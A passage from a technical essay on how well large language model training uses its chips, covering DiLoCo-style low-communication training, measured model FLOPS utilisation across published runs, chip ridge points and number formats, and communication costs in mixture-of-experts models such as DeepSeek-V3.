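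Sharded traffic depends on tokens, so the second ratio from *Tale of Two Cs* applies here, and it did not fall either. Pati and colleagues assumed that a chip exchanges gradients after one small batch of perhaps 4,096 tokens. But a pipeline processes many batches before the weights change, so the copies can exchange gradients only at the end of the step. Llama 3 used 16 million tokens per step over 128 copies, or about 131,000 tokens per copy. This is 32 times the assumed figure and well above the 19,800 that an H100 needs for traffic between servers.

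**Faster links between more chips.** The usual ring all-reduce, in which the chips pass partial sums around a circle, makes each chip send nearly twice the size of the result. In the forward pass, each chip does 24D²/t FLOPs per token and sends 8D(t − 1)/t bytes, so its intensity is

$$\frac{3D}{t-1}.$$

For a layer of Llama 3's width split across eight chips, this gives about 7,000 FLOPs per byte. Communication over NVLink takes 31% as long as the arithmetic would at peak, a noticeable but tolerable overhead. Splitting the layer across 250 chips would reduce the ratio to about 200 FLOPs per byte, and communication would take 11 times as long as the arithmetic, even if NVLink connected all the chips.

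NVLink connects eight GPUs in a standard H100 server, so for years a layer was usually split into at most eight slices. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs by NVLink in one rack, with twice the bandwidth per chip. The chips are also more than twice as fast, so a B200 needs about 2,500 FLOPs per byte communicated for computing to take as long as communicating, slightly more than an H100 needs. At Llama 3's width, 16 slices would exceed that with 3,300 FLOPs per byte, but 72 would give only 690. A layer would have to be about 59,000 wide for 72 slices to reach 2,500. Pati and colleagues point out that adding up the partial results in the switches would halve the traffic. That would also halve the width needed. Rack-scale links let engineers go somewhat past eight slices, but they don't make hundreds of slices efficient.

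The forecast was more accurate about hardware. Pati and colleagues report that FLOPS grew seven times and bandwidth 1.7 times from one AMD generation to the next. Their other pair of figures, five times for FLOPS and two times for bandwidth, fits NVIDIA's V100 and A100 only if the A100's rate includes its speedup for sparse matrices. Dense FLOPS grew 2.5 times. But the FLOPs needed per byte of NVLink traffic then doubled from the A100 to the H100, and the B200 needs 2.4 times as many as the A100, which is within the two-to-four-times range they considered. If teams had split models into hundreds of slices, communication would have dominated training much as Pati and colleagues projected.

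### Exchanging weights less often

Data parallelism doesn't benefit from width, but training teams can change how often the copies exchange anything. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does this:

1. Each of M copies of the model trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data.
2. Each copy subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with.
3. The copies average these differences and treat the average as a gradient for the shared weights, which they update with a second optimiser.
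4. Every copy continues from the new shared weights.

The copies exchange as much data as in one ordinary step, but only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. Peak traffic stays the same because all the weights still have to move at once.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes: copies exchange only three layers at a time, keep training while the data travel, and compress each number to four bits. The table gives the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, needed between two sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time in their simulations.

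| Method | 1 billion weights | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| Three layers at a time, with overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| The same with four-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With overlap, the largest model needs the least bandwidth. Douillard and colleagues call this the main advantage of their method and attribute it to the square-cube law. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the copies exchange weights, and Ryabinin and colleagues had excluded weight exchange from the law. In the simulation, the model grows 100-fold but the time per step grows only 49-fold, from 0.1 to 4.9 seconds. The largest model therefore has about twice as many weights to exchange per second of computing, and the two methods without overlap need correspondingly more bandwidth.

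Depth better explains the fall in required bandwidth. The small model has 24 layers and the large one has 108, so three layers are an eighth of the small model and a thirty-sixth of the large one. The chips have about one step to send those three layers. Dividing their size by the step time gives a bandwidth that falls by 55% from the smallest model to the largest, close to the 53% fall in the simulated requirement for 99% utilisation. Cutting the small model into finer pieces should give it much of the same benefit.

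Douillard and colleagues also trained real models. After 250 billion tokens, one with a billion weights reached the same loss (the error in predicting text) as one trained with ordinary data parallelism, while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. At one gigabit per second, they estimate that training would take 9 hours instead of 1,097.

Larger models do seem to have an advantage in this kind of training, but it comes from how they learn. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo, with an exchange every 30 steps, to data parallelism on the same number of tokens. The table gives the difference in final loss, where a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

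| Copies | 35 million weights | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.4% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | not tested | not tested |

A single copy exchanges nothing with other copies, so its gain comes from the second optimiser alone. Compared with that row, splitting the training between two copies raises the loss by almost 1% at 35 million weights and not at all at 10 billion. With four copies the increase shrinks from 2% to 0.5%, although it barely changes between 4 and 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them, which may explain why the increase stops shrinking. They also varied H from 1 to 300 and found that long gaps between exchanges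 raise the loss less in larger models. A larger model can therefore use a larger H and do more computing per byte exchanged.

DiLoCo's best batch size was also larger than data parallelism's, and it grew with the number of model copies. A team can therefore use more chips on a run and still give each one enough tokens to keep it busy.

Utilisation figures don't account for a higher loss. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data-parallel runs, a model with 10 billion weights would have to be about 3% larger to make up for a 0.3% higher loss. If training tokens grow in proportion to weights, that means about 6% more compute. The same calculation for eight copies at 2.4 billion weights gives about a quarter more compute, which would cancel almost all the gain from raising utilisation from 75% to 95%.

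Work in 2026 has mostly tried to remove the remaining waiting. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) runs its main exchange while training continues. The paper estimates that eight workers with 200-megabit links could process a trillion tokens in about 16 weeks, compared with 29 for plain DiLoCo. But if the link is too slow for the exchange to overlap fully with training, utilisation can drop below plain DiLoCo's.

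In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each copy of the model keep training without waiting for slow or broken copies. With eight copies, their models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights did as well on standard tests as models trained with data parallelism. They also spread a 12-billion-weight run over sites across the United States, and it ran about as fast as in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, but the team had not reserved the extra bandwidth that a serious attempt at it would use.

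The method also helps when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, eight independent copies did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for data parallelism that drops failed chips and continues.

These trained models are far smaller than the ones for which bandwidth is scarcest. For a 405-billion-weight model, Charles and colleagues calculate that exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step would cut the bandwidth needed for 95% utilisation from 324 to 34 gigabits per second. That simulation covers only time, so it would be an extrapolation to say that the loss keeps improving relative to data parallelism at that size, which is 40 times that of their largest trained model.

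## Measured utilisation in dense training runs, 2020 to 2026

A pipeline does more FLOPs per byte as its layers get wider, but sharded data parallelism does not, so calculation alone can't show whether large models train closer to peak. Measurements can help, though most published comparisons change other things along with model size, usually the number of chips, the batch size and the software. The measurements below are for dense models, in which every token uses every weight.

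### Larger models on the same kind of chip

In the earliest tests, utilisation fell with size. *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced NVIDIA's software for training models too large for one GPU. A model with 1.2 billion weights ran at 39 teraFLOPS on one V100, 30% of peak. With 8.3 billion weights split over eight GPUs, each GPU ran at 77% of that rate, or about 23% of peak. On 512 GPUs, each ran at 74% of the single-GPU rate. Better software then raised utilisation by more than size had lowered it. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM’s Supercharged V1.0* reports that the same 1.2-billion-weight model later reached 62.4 teraFLOPS on one GPU, 48% of peak.

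By 2021 the trend had reversed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* gives results for ten models on A100s, six of which appear below. The last column estimates how the time for tensor-parallel traffic compares with the time for the forward pass's arithmetic at peak FLOPS, using the ring all-reduce formula of 3D/(t − 1) FLOPs per byte for t slices.

| Weights | Width | GPUs | Slices per layer | Share of peak | Traffic relative to arithmetic |
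|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2,304 | 32 | 1 | 44% | none |
| 7.5 billion | 4,096 | 128 | 4 | 46% | 25% |
| 18.4 billion | 6,144 | 256 | 8 | 43% | 39% |
| 76.1 billion | 10,240 | 1,024 | 8 | 45% | 24% |
| 310 billion | 16,384 | 1,920 | 8 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 25,600 | 3,072 | 8 | 52% | 9% |

The shares of peak FLOPS include the work of recomputing activations. Excluding that work, MFU rises with model size from about 33% to 39%. The first 45-fold increase in size, to 76 billion weights, adds only one percentage point.

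The paper attributes the rise to larger matrix multiplications, with no significant increase in communication time relative to computation. Larger multiplications can't have helped by relieving a limit on HBM bandwidth. Even if a GPU processed only one 2,048-token sequence at a time, the thinnest weight multiplication in any of these models would do about 510 FLOPs per byte, well above the A100's ridge point of 156.

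Traffic between chips fits the results better. Up to 18.4 billion weights, the number of slices grew faster than the width, and utilisation was lowest where the estimated traffic was highest. Beyond that size, the number of slices stayed at eight while the width quadrupled. Over a whole training step, the resulting fall in traffic would account for a little over half of the rise in utilisation from 43% to 52%. Normalisation and similar operations probably explain much of the rest, because every chip repeated some of them in full and their share of the time also falls as width increases.

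Another test in the same paper kept the width at 20,480 and added layers, growing the model from 3 layers on 8 GPUs to 24 layers on 64 GPUs, or from 15 to 121 billion weights. The matrices stayed the same size, but the longer pipeline left GPUs idle for more of each step. Throughput per GPU fell less with a larger batch. Adding layers therefore doesn't bring the gain that wider layers can.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports a steeper rise in NVIDIA's tests on A100s, from 41.5% MFU at 22 billion parameters to 56.3% at one trillion.

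For H100s, NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* reports that MFU rises from 41% for the smallest model to 47–48% for the largest. It attributes the rise to the higher arithmetic intensity of larger multiplications. This explanation has the same weakness as the one for the A100 results. NVIDIA's *Megatron Core* has more useful results, in which each model ran on two different numbers of H100s with the same batch.

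| Weights | Fewer GPUs | MFU | More GPUs | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion | 16 | 45% | 64 | 42% |
| 19.7 billion | 128 | 44% | 512 | 43% |
| 78 billion | 512 | 45% | 1,536 | 42% |
| 314 billion | 1,024 | 50% | 3,072 | 47% |
| 509 billion | 1,280 | 48% | 3,840 | 43% |

The largest model was 240 times the size of the smallest. Its MFU was three points higher in the runs with fewer GPUs and one point higher in the runs with more. Tripling or quadrupling the number of GPUs lowered MFU by one to five points, so the 509-billion-weight model had a lower MFU on 3,840 GPUs than the 2.1-billion-weight model had on 16.

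The closest recent equivalent compares three Llama 3 models in 8-bit arithmetic. The table converts the speeds that NVIDIA's *Performance* reports for the company's November 2025 software into shares of the 8-bit dense peak. That peak is 1,979 teraFLOPS for the H100 and 5,000 teraFLOPS for each GPU in the GB200 and GB300, two Blackwell systems.

| Model | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 32% | 39% |
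| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 37% | 41% | 50% |

Utilisation rises with model size on both Blackwell systems and stays flat on the H100, but the batch sizes differed. In each step, the largest model had six sequences per GPU on GB300 and half a sequence per GPU on H100, where the smallest model had 16. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Performance* listed the largest model at 42% utilisation on the same number of H100s with three times the batch, though newer software may account for part of that gain. NVIDIA's *Performance* for April 2026 shows the 405-billion-weight model achieving 8–30% more FLOPS per GPU than the 70-billion-weight model in all six pairings of Blackwell system and number format.

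Size matters more for very small models. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. MFU was about 50% for the middle sizes and lower at both ends. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, processed 664,000 tokens per second, an MFU of about 16% by the rule of six. Fixed overheads, such as starting operations and synchronising the GPUs, took up a large share of its time. The largest, with 6 billion weights, processed 45,000 tokens per second, an MFU of about 41%.

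### Adding chips to a fixed model

Engineers distinguish strong scaling, in which more chips do the same work, from weak scaling, in which the work grows with the number of chips. Groups use "weak scaling" for two different tests. NVIDIA enlarges the model as it adds chips, while other groups keep the model fixed and enlarge only the batch.

Utilisation falls when GPUs are added but the model and batch size stay fixed. NVIDIA trained a model with 177 billion weights on 96 to 4,608 H100s, with the batch fixed at 1,152 sequences per step, and MFU fell from 47% to 42%. Meta's technical report on Llama 3 shows the same effect in a real run, where doubling the number of H100s from 8,192 to 16,384 at 16 million tokens per step lowered MFU from 43% to 41%.

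Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, found much larger losses in utilisation. They trained Llama 2 models with sharded data parallelism on up to 2,048 H100s. With 32 sequences per step, going from 16 to 256 GPUs cut MFU from 40% to under 15%, even with the best layout for each GPU count. That batch had only about 131,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of Llama 3's, so at 256 GPUs each GPU had about 500 tokens per step.

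Utilisation also fell when the work per GPU stayed constant at two sequences of 4,096 tokens. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU dropped by 37%. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so energy per token rose by about half.

Fernandez and colleagues attribute this loss to latency. Bandwidth formulas don't predict it, because each GPU's traffic barely changes as more GPUs are added. To collect the slices of a weight matrix, the software passes them around a ring of GPUs, and each extra GPU adds another transfer with its own delay. Up to about 128 GPUs, the computation took long enough to hide these transfers.

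*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same kind of test for a much larger model, with a trillion weights, on Frontier, an American supercomputer with AMD GPUs. The model kept 100% of its throughput per GPU when the number of GPUs and the batch size both tripled. When the batch was instead fixed at 8,000 sequences, it kept 87% on 3,072 GPUs.

Differences in how much arithmetic each chip does per training step explain most of the disagreement. The table's estimates use six FLOPs per weight per token and assume sequences of 2,048 tokens for Frontier and 4,096 for NVIDIA's 177-billion-weight model.

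| Test | Chips | Trillion FLOPs per chip per step | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 1.7 billion to 1 trillion weights | 32 to 3,072 | 330 to 12,400 | MFU rises from about 33% to 39% |
| Frontier, 1 trillion weights, growing batch | 1,024 to 3,072 | 38,000 throughout | unchanged |
| NVIDIA, 177 billion weights, fixed batch | 96 to 4,608 | 52,000 to 1,100 | MFU falls from 47% to 42% |
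| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion weights, growing batch | 128 to 2,048 | 340 throughout | falls by 37% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion weights, fixed batch | 16 to 256 | 340 to 22 | MFU falls from 40% to under 15% |

In the Megatron-LM test, the number of GPUs grew 96-fold and the arithmetic each GPU did per step grew 37-fold. This spread the time spent exchanging gradients, running the optimiser and doing other once-per-step work over more arithmetic. Adding chips to a fixed batch has the opposite effect. A larger model can therefore raise utilisation, but larger models are usually trained on more chips, which lowers it.

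Utilisation also depends on how the model is divided across GPUs. The Megatron-LM paper compared two methods on a model with 175 billion weights and 1,536 sequences per step. With tensor and pipeline parallelism, going from 384 to 1,536 A100s lowered the rate from 153 to 141 teraFLOPS per GPU, a loss of 8%. With sharded data parallelism alone, the rate fell from 144 to 44, a loss of 69%. In the sharded version, each GPU processed four sequences per step with 384 GPUs and only one with 1,536, while the traffic for collecting weights stayed about the same.

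Some of the loss that Fernandez and colleagues measured was therefore avoidable. In their largest test, on 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53%. Tensor parallelism reduces the number of copies across which each weight is sharded, so the communication rings are shorter. The same gain in the run that lost 37% would bring it back to about 96% of the rate at 128 GPUs.

Fernandez and colleagues also found that utilisation fell as models grew from 1 to 70 billion weights, the opposite of NVIDIA's result. Even with the best combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism they found at each size, more of the communication did not overlap with computation in the larger models. This fits the exception to the square-cube law for sharded data parallelism. NVIDIA's larger models had fewer copies and more sequences per copy, which reduced this communication overhead.

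Longer sequences raised utilisation in their tests, because each GPU had more tokens to process and no more weights to exchange.

### Large named runs

The table lists dense training runs and large-scale tests with published utilisation figures. Google calculated the MFU for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG in its technical report on PaLM. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the same 38–43% range for Llama 3.1 as Meta's report.

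| Run | Year | Weights | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | V100s, number not given | 21.3% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 2,240 A100s | 30.2% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46.2% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 175 billion | 12,288 A100-generation GPUs | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Deep Ignorance | 2025 | 6.9 billion | H100s, number not given | 56% |

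These runs show no consistent relation between model size and utilisation. The smallest model has the highest MFU, and the two models with 175 billion weights differ in MFU by 34 percentage points.

PaLM's model FLOPS utilisation (MFU) was 46.2%. Its hardware utilisation was higher, at 57.8%, because that measure also counts the work of recomputing activations. The 52% reported for Megatron-LM's trillion-parameter model is hardware utilisation, so it is comparable with PaLM's 57.8%. In MFU, PaLM was ahead by about seven points.

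Software explains some of the largest differences. In 2022, a year after the Megatron-Turing run, NVIDIA trained another model with 530 billion weights on the same number of A100s. Utilisation was 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with the method that recomputes only part of attention. The higher figure is 24 points above the Megatron-Turing run, a larger gap than any between model sizes in NVIDIA's tests.

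*MegaScale* (2024), which describes ByteDance's training system, also compares software on identical hardware. On 12,288 GPUs, the system's MFU was 14 percentage points higher than Megatron-LM's for the same model. In a separate test on 256 GPUs, overlapping communication with computation added 6.2 points, and more efficient operators added 1.7.

Few recent figures exist for large dense models because frontier laboratories seldom publish utilisation and many developers have moved to mixture-of-experts models. Mixture-of-experts models often have lower MFU. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for one on B300s. NVIDIA's *Performance* for August 2026 lists only mixture-of-experts models.

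In *The AI Brick Wall* (2023), written for SemiAnalysis, Patel estimated training costs by assuming that utilisation of A100s would rise from 40% to 60% with larger models. He gave the reasoning in *How Nvidia’s CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (2023), where he argued that the arithmetic a model requires grows faster than its demands on memory. Both articles treat about 60% as the practical upper limit.

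NVIDIA's 2022 results fit this range well, since MFU rose from 41.5% to 56.3% on A100s. But the range describes well-tuned tests on one type of chip and is a poor guide to what a given model will reach. Later in 2023, Hagemann and colleagues reached 70.5% with a Llama model of only 13 billion weights on 64 A100s. An optimised program for normalisation raised MFU by up to 14 points and saved enough memory for the model to fit on one GPU without tensor or pipeline parallelism, though the optimiser's data was still split among the GPUs. A faster version of FlashAttention added 4 to 13 points. Changes in software could therefore produce most of the gain that Patel expected from size. Each benchmark ran for only ten steps, so the figures exclude the interruptions that a run lasting months would have.

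*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that MFU decreases with scale. This is true when a fixed batch is split across more chips, but not as a general rule about model size. When layers widen and each copy of the model processes more tokens per step, communication and pipeline idle time can both shrink relative to the arithmetic.

### How ridge points have moved

Larger models have usually been trained later, on newer chips, so a comparison across years also compares hardware. The table gives the FLOPs per byte needed to reach each chip's stated peak. The V100, A100 and H100 rows use the specifications in Fernandez and colleagues' appendix. The Blackwell rows use 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and, for 16-bit arithmetic, 2,500 teraFLOPS, which *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives for the GB200 from NVIDIA's specifications. The last column halves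 NVIDIA's NVLink bandwidths to count only one direction.

| Chip | HBM, 16-bit | HBM, 8-bit | HBM, 4-bit | NVLink, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 139 | – | – | 830 |
| A100 | 156 | – | – | 1,040 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 | – | 2,200 |
| GB200 | 313 | 625 | 1,250 | 2,800 |
| GB300 | 313 | 625 | 1,875 | 2,800 |

A dash means the chip has no floating-point matrix arithmetic in that format. NVIDIA's announced figures for Rubin, its 2026 successor to Blackwell, are 35,000 teraFLOPS for 4-bit training and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which gives about 1,600 FLOPs per byte. Based on the figures in *How To Scale Your Model*, the 16-bit ridge point is 240 for Google's TPU v5e and about 570 for its TPU v6e.

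The largest jump in peak 16-bit arithmetic rate came between the A100 and the H100, when the ridge points for both HBM and NVLink roughly doubled. Fernandez and colleagues trained the same model on both chips, using the best layout for each, and MFU fell from 59.7% on the A100 to 40.8% on the H100. This 19-point drop is larger than the gain from increasing model size in any of NVIDIA's tests. The H100 still trained the model about 2.2 times as fast, because its peak rate is more than three times as high.

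Patel had described fears of such a fall in January 2023, writing that FLOPS would grow more than sixfold from the A100 to the H100 and memory bandwidth only 1.65-fold. The sixfold figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the A100 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H100. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the increase is 3.2-fold. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the lower MFU mainly to communication between chips rather than to memory bandwidth, because faster computation left less time to overlap with communication.

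A higher ridge point doesn't always mean lower utilisation. In one set of tests, utilisation improved from the V100 to the A100 because the A100's programs were better optimised and its HBM ridge point was only 12% higher.

### The long-run trend and narrower numbers

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 20 years, peak FLOPS in server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. In total, FLOPS grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. At those rates, the ridge point for memory nearly doubles every two years, and the one for interconnects slightly more than doubles.

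The trend overstates how much harder dense training has become. Extending it over the seven years from the V100 to the GB200 gives a ninefold rise in the HBM ridge point, but in 16-bit arithmetic the ridge point rose only 2.3-fold. The rise is ninefold when comparing each chip's fastest format, which is 16-bit on the V100 and 4-bit on the GB200.

Most of that ninefold rise comes from using narrower numbers, which also take fewer bytes to move. A wide matrix multiplication on a GB200 therefore needs about 313 tokens to become compute-bound in any of the three formats. On a GB300 it needs about 470 with 4-bit numbers, because the chip's 4-bit rate is six times its 16-bit rate. These figures apply only if all inputs and outputs use the narrow format, but training software often writes results in 16 bits.

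Gholami and colleagues argue that memory has become the main bottleneck "particularly in serving", where a model generates one token at a time. They measured inference on a CPU, so their results don't show that large weight multiplications in training are memory-bound. The trend in interconnects is more relevant to training large models.

Narrow number formats lower utilisation when the rest of the training step doesn't speed up with the multiplications. NVIDIA's June 2026 results for the 405-billion-weight Llama model show this on Blackwell.

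| System | Format | TeraFLOPS per GPU | Share of that format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 8-bit | 2,129 | 43% |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 2,944 | 29% |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 2,646 | 53% |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 3,575 | 24% |

Switching the GB300 from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic triples its peak FLOPS but raises training speed by only 35%, so utilisation falls by more than half. Attention's softmax, the optimiser and much of the communication take as long as before, and converting numbers to four bits adds work.

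The choice of peak can also reverse the comparison. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures its 4-bit runs against the 16-bit peak, and describes the result as a measure of effective speed, not of how busy the 4-bit units are. The 4-bit run on GB200 has an MFU of 118% by that convention. An MFU figure for an 8-bit or 4-bit run therefore means little unless the team names the peak it used.

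### Stated and attainable peaks

*How To Scale Your Model* gives a usual limit of 80–85% of stated peak for the H100. The same limit applies to the B200, while TPUs can get closer to 95%.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports utilisation against both the H100's stated peak and an estimate of the highest rate that matrix multiplication can reach on the chip. Its training runs averaged 558 teraFLOPS per H100, which is 56% of the stated peak of 989 and 70% of the estimated limit of 794.5. Software improvements alone could therefore raise the rate by at most about 42%, rather than the 77% implied by the stated peak.

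The same correction nearly removes the difference between PaLM and Llama 3. PaLM reached 46% of stated peak on TPU v4s, and Llama 3 reached 41% on 16,384 H100s. If a TPU v4 can reach 95% of its stated peak and an H100 can reach 794.5 teraFLOPS, PaLM ran at 49% of the achievable rate and Llama 3 at 51%.

On other GPUs, the gap between advertised and measured peak throughput varies widely. *LLMQ* (2025), which covers training on consumer hardware, timed a multiplication of two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices at about 270 teraFLOPS on an L40S, a data-centre GPU. That is three quarters of the advertised 362. In similar tests, an RTX 4090 gaming card reached about 103% of its advertised peak and an RTX 5060 Ti up to 108%. A training run at 50% MFU would therefore use about two thirds of the L40S's measured peak, but less than half of either gaming card's.

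## Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, adding weights always adds arithmetic. This isn't always true of mixture-of-experts models, because in most of their layers a router picks only a few of the experts for each token. *How To Scale Your Model* describes such a layer, to a first approximation, as a dense layer with E feed-forward blocks instead of one. The number of weights grows with E, but the arithmetic per token grows only with K, the number of experts each token uses.

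DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and each token uses 37 billion of them. The model's width is 7,168. In 58 of its 61 layers, there are 256 routed experts, each with an inner width of 2,048. In each of these layers, the router sends every token to eight routed experts, and one shared expert processes all tokens.

### Tokens per expert

If N tokens are spread evenly over the experts, each expert receives NK/E of them. This count takes the place of B in the intensity formula for a single multiplication. For an expert with inner width F,

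$$\text{FLOPs per byte} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{E}{NK} + \dfrac{1}{D} + \dfrac{1}{F}}.$$

Suppose one chip holds 4,096 tokens and a full set of DeepSeek-V3's experts. Each expert gets 4,096 × 8/256 = 128 tokens, and its multiplications do about 118 FLOPs per byte. An H100's ridge point is 295 FLOPs per byte, so these multiplications can reach at most 40% of peak. A dense feed-forward block with the same arithmetic per token would have an inner width of 18,432 (nine times each expert's 2,048) and do about 2,280 FLOPs per byte with the same tokens.

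Doubling this model's width to 14,336 barely raises the intensity, from 118 to 119. Doubling the number of experts to 512 adds about 650 billion weights and cuts the intensity to 62, because each expert now gets only 64 tokens. A model with more total weights can therefore be further from the ridge point on one chip than a smaller one.

Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *SonicMoE*, derive a similar formula for a whole expert and point out two unfavourable trends in recent models, which have narrower experts and use a smaller fraction of them. Qwen3-Next, for example, uses 10 of 512 experts for each token, so 4,096 tokens would give each expert an average of 80.

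Small token counts also waste arithmetic on padding, because the last tile for each expert, often 128 tokens high, is usually partly empty. If half a tile is empty on average, the padding adds about 12% to the work at 512 tokens per expert but less than 1% at 8,192. Guo and colleagues avoid this padding by rounding the number of tokens each expert receives to a multiple of the tile height, which changes each expert's count by at most one tile. With 256 experts and four used per token, this made the expert computation about 16% faster on an H100. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights this way, which did about as well on standard tests as models with ordinary routing.

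### Pooling tokens from many chips

Expert parallelism increases the number of tokens each expert processes, because each expert receives tokens from every chip in the group. The table shows the effect for DeepSeek-V3's experts on H100s, with 4,096 tokens from each chip.

| Chips pooled | Tokens per expert | FLOPs per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 118 | 40% |
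| 2 | 256 | 221 | 75% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 623 | 100% |
| 64 | 8,192 | 1,330 | 100% |

Pooling three chips would be enough to pass the ridge point, so DeepSeek more likely pooled 64 because of memory. The 256 experts in a single layer have 11.3 billion weights, which take up 22.5 gigabytes in bf16, before counting gradients. With 64 chips, each chip holds four experts per layer.

The number of tokens each expert receives also affects the exchange of gradients between copies of the model. In a dense model, the number of FLOPs a chip does per byte of gradient equals the number of tokens it processes between exchanges. For an expert, only the tokens routed to it count. DeepSeek still had enough tokens per expert because it used about 63 million tokens per step and only two copies of the experts. Each copy of an expert therefore processed nearly a million tokens between exchanges, far more than the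 19,800 an H100 needs to keep the network from limiting its speed.

### Arithmetic per byte sent

Pooling solves the HBM problem by sending tokens between chips over slower links. For each expert a token uses on another chip, the token's vector must travel to that chip and a result vector must return. Sending the tokens out and returning the results are each an all-to-all, an exchange in which every chip in the group sends different data to every other chip.

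The vectors have D numbers each, so the round trip moves 4D bytes in bf16. An expert in a current model usually has three matrices of D × F weights, and it does 6DF FLOPs on the token in the forward pass. The ratio is

$$\frac{6DF}{4D} = 1.5F \text{ FLOPs per byte sent}.$$

The model's width, D, cancels out of the experts' arithmetic per byte, which also doesn't depend on the number of experts or the total number of weights. In a dense pipeline, the arithmetic per byte grows with D. A mixture-of-experts layer gets some of that benefit from its attention block, whose weight multiplications grow with D² per token, but none from its experts.

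The next table gives the expert width at which the all-to-alls would take exactly as long as the experts' arithmetic at 16-bit peak.

| Link | Chips it connects | FLOPs per byte needed | Expert width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 server | 8 | 2,200 | 1,470 |
| NVLink, GB200 rack | 72 | 2,800 | 1,870 |
| Network between H100 servers | thousands | 19,800 | 13,200 |

The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass for the same traffic, so the expert width needed over a whole training step is a third smaller than for the forward pass alone. DeepSeek-V3's experts are 2,048 wide, which is easily wide enough for NVLink but far too narrow for the network between nodes.

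Narrow experts are therefore the main difficulty. If a designer splits each expert into two of half the width and routes each token to twice as many, the arithmetic stays the same but the traffic doubles. Adding experts of the same width doesn't change the traffic per token.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, argues that communication fundamentally limits mixture-of-experts training unless engineers design the parallelism around it, because the number of weights grows faster than the arithmetic per token. The formula suggests that this effect is indirect. More weights need more chips to hold them, and once those chips no longer fit in one server, their traffic moves from NVLink to a network with a ninth of the bandwidth.

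One solution is to keep each group inside a server. In *MegaScale-MoE*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe how ByteDance does this, with pipeline parallelism between servers. They compare expert parallelism with tensor parallelism, which would cut every expert into slices. With K experts per token and n chips, expert parallelism sends K/n times as much data, so with two experts per token and eight chips it sends a quarter as much. Once K exceeds n, giving every chip all the tokens and having it discard those it doesn't need sends less data. In their timings, this was already faster above six experts per token, because the all-to-all exchange it replaces uses the links less efficiently.

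Before these changes, even a company with much experience of large runs spent a large share of training time on communication. Jin and colleagues found that communication took 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of total training time for one internal model on H100-generation GPUs.

### How DeepSeek hid the traffic

DeepSeek spread its 64-chip groups over eight servers, so most tokens had to cross the network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the resulting ratio of computation to communication as about 1:1. If the chips had alternated between computing and communicating, they would have spent roughly half their time waiting.

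DeepSeek first reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed the network once for each server and then travelled over NVLink to the GPUs that held its experts, so it made at most four network trips instead of eight. DeepSeek also sent tokens as one-byte numbers, but returned the results in bf16.

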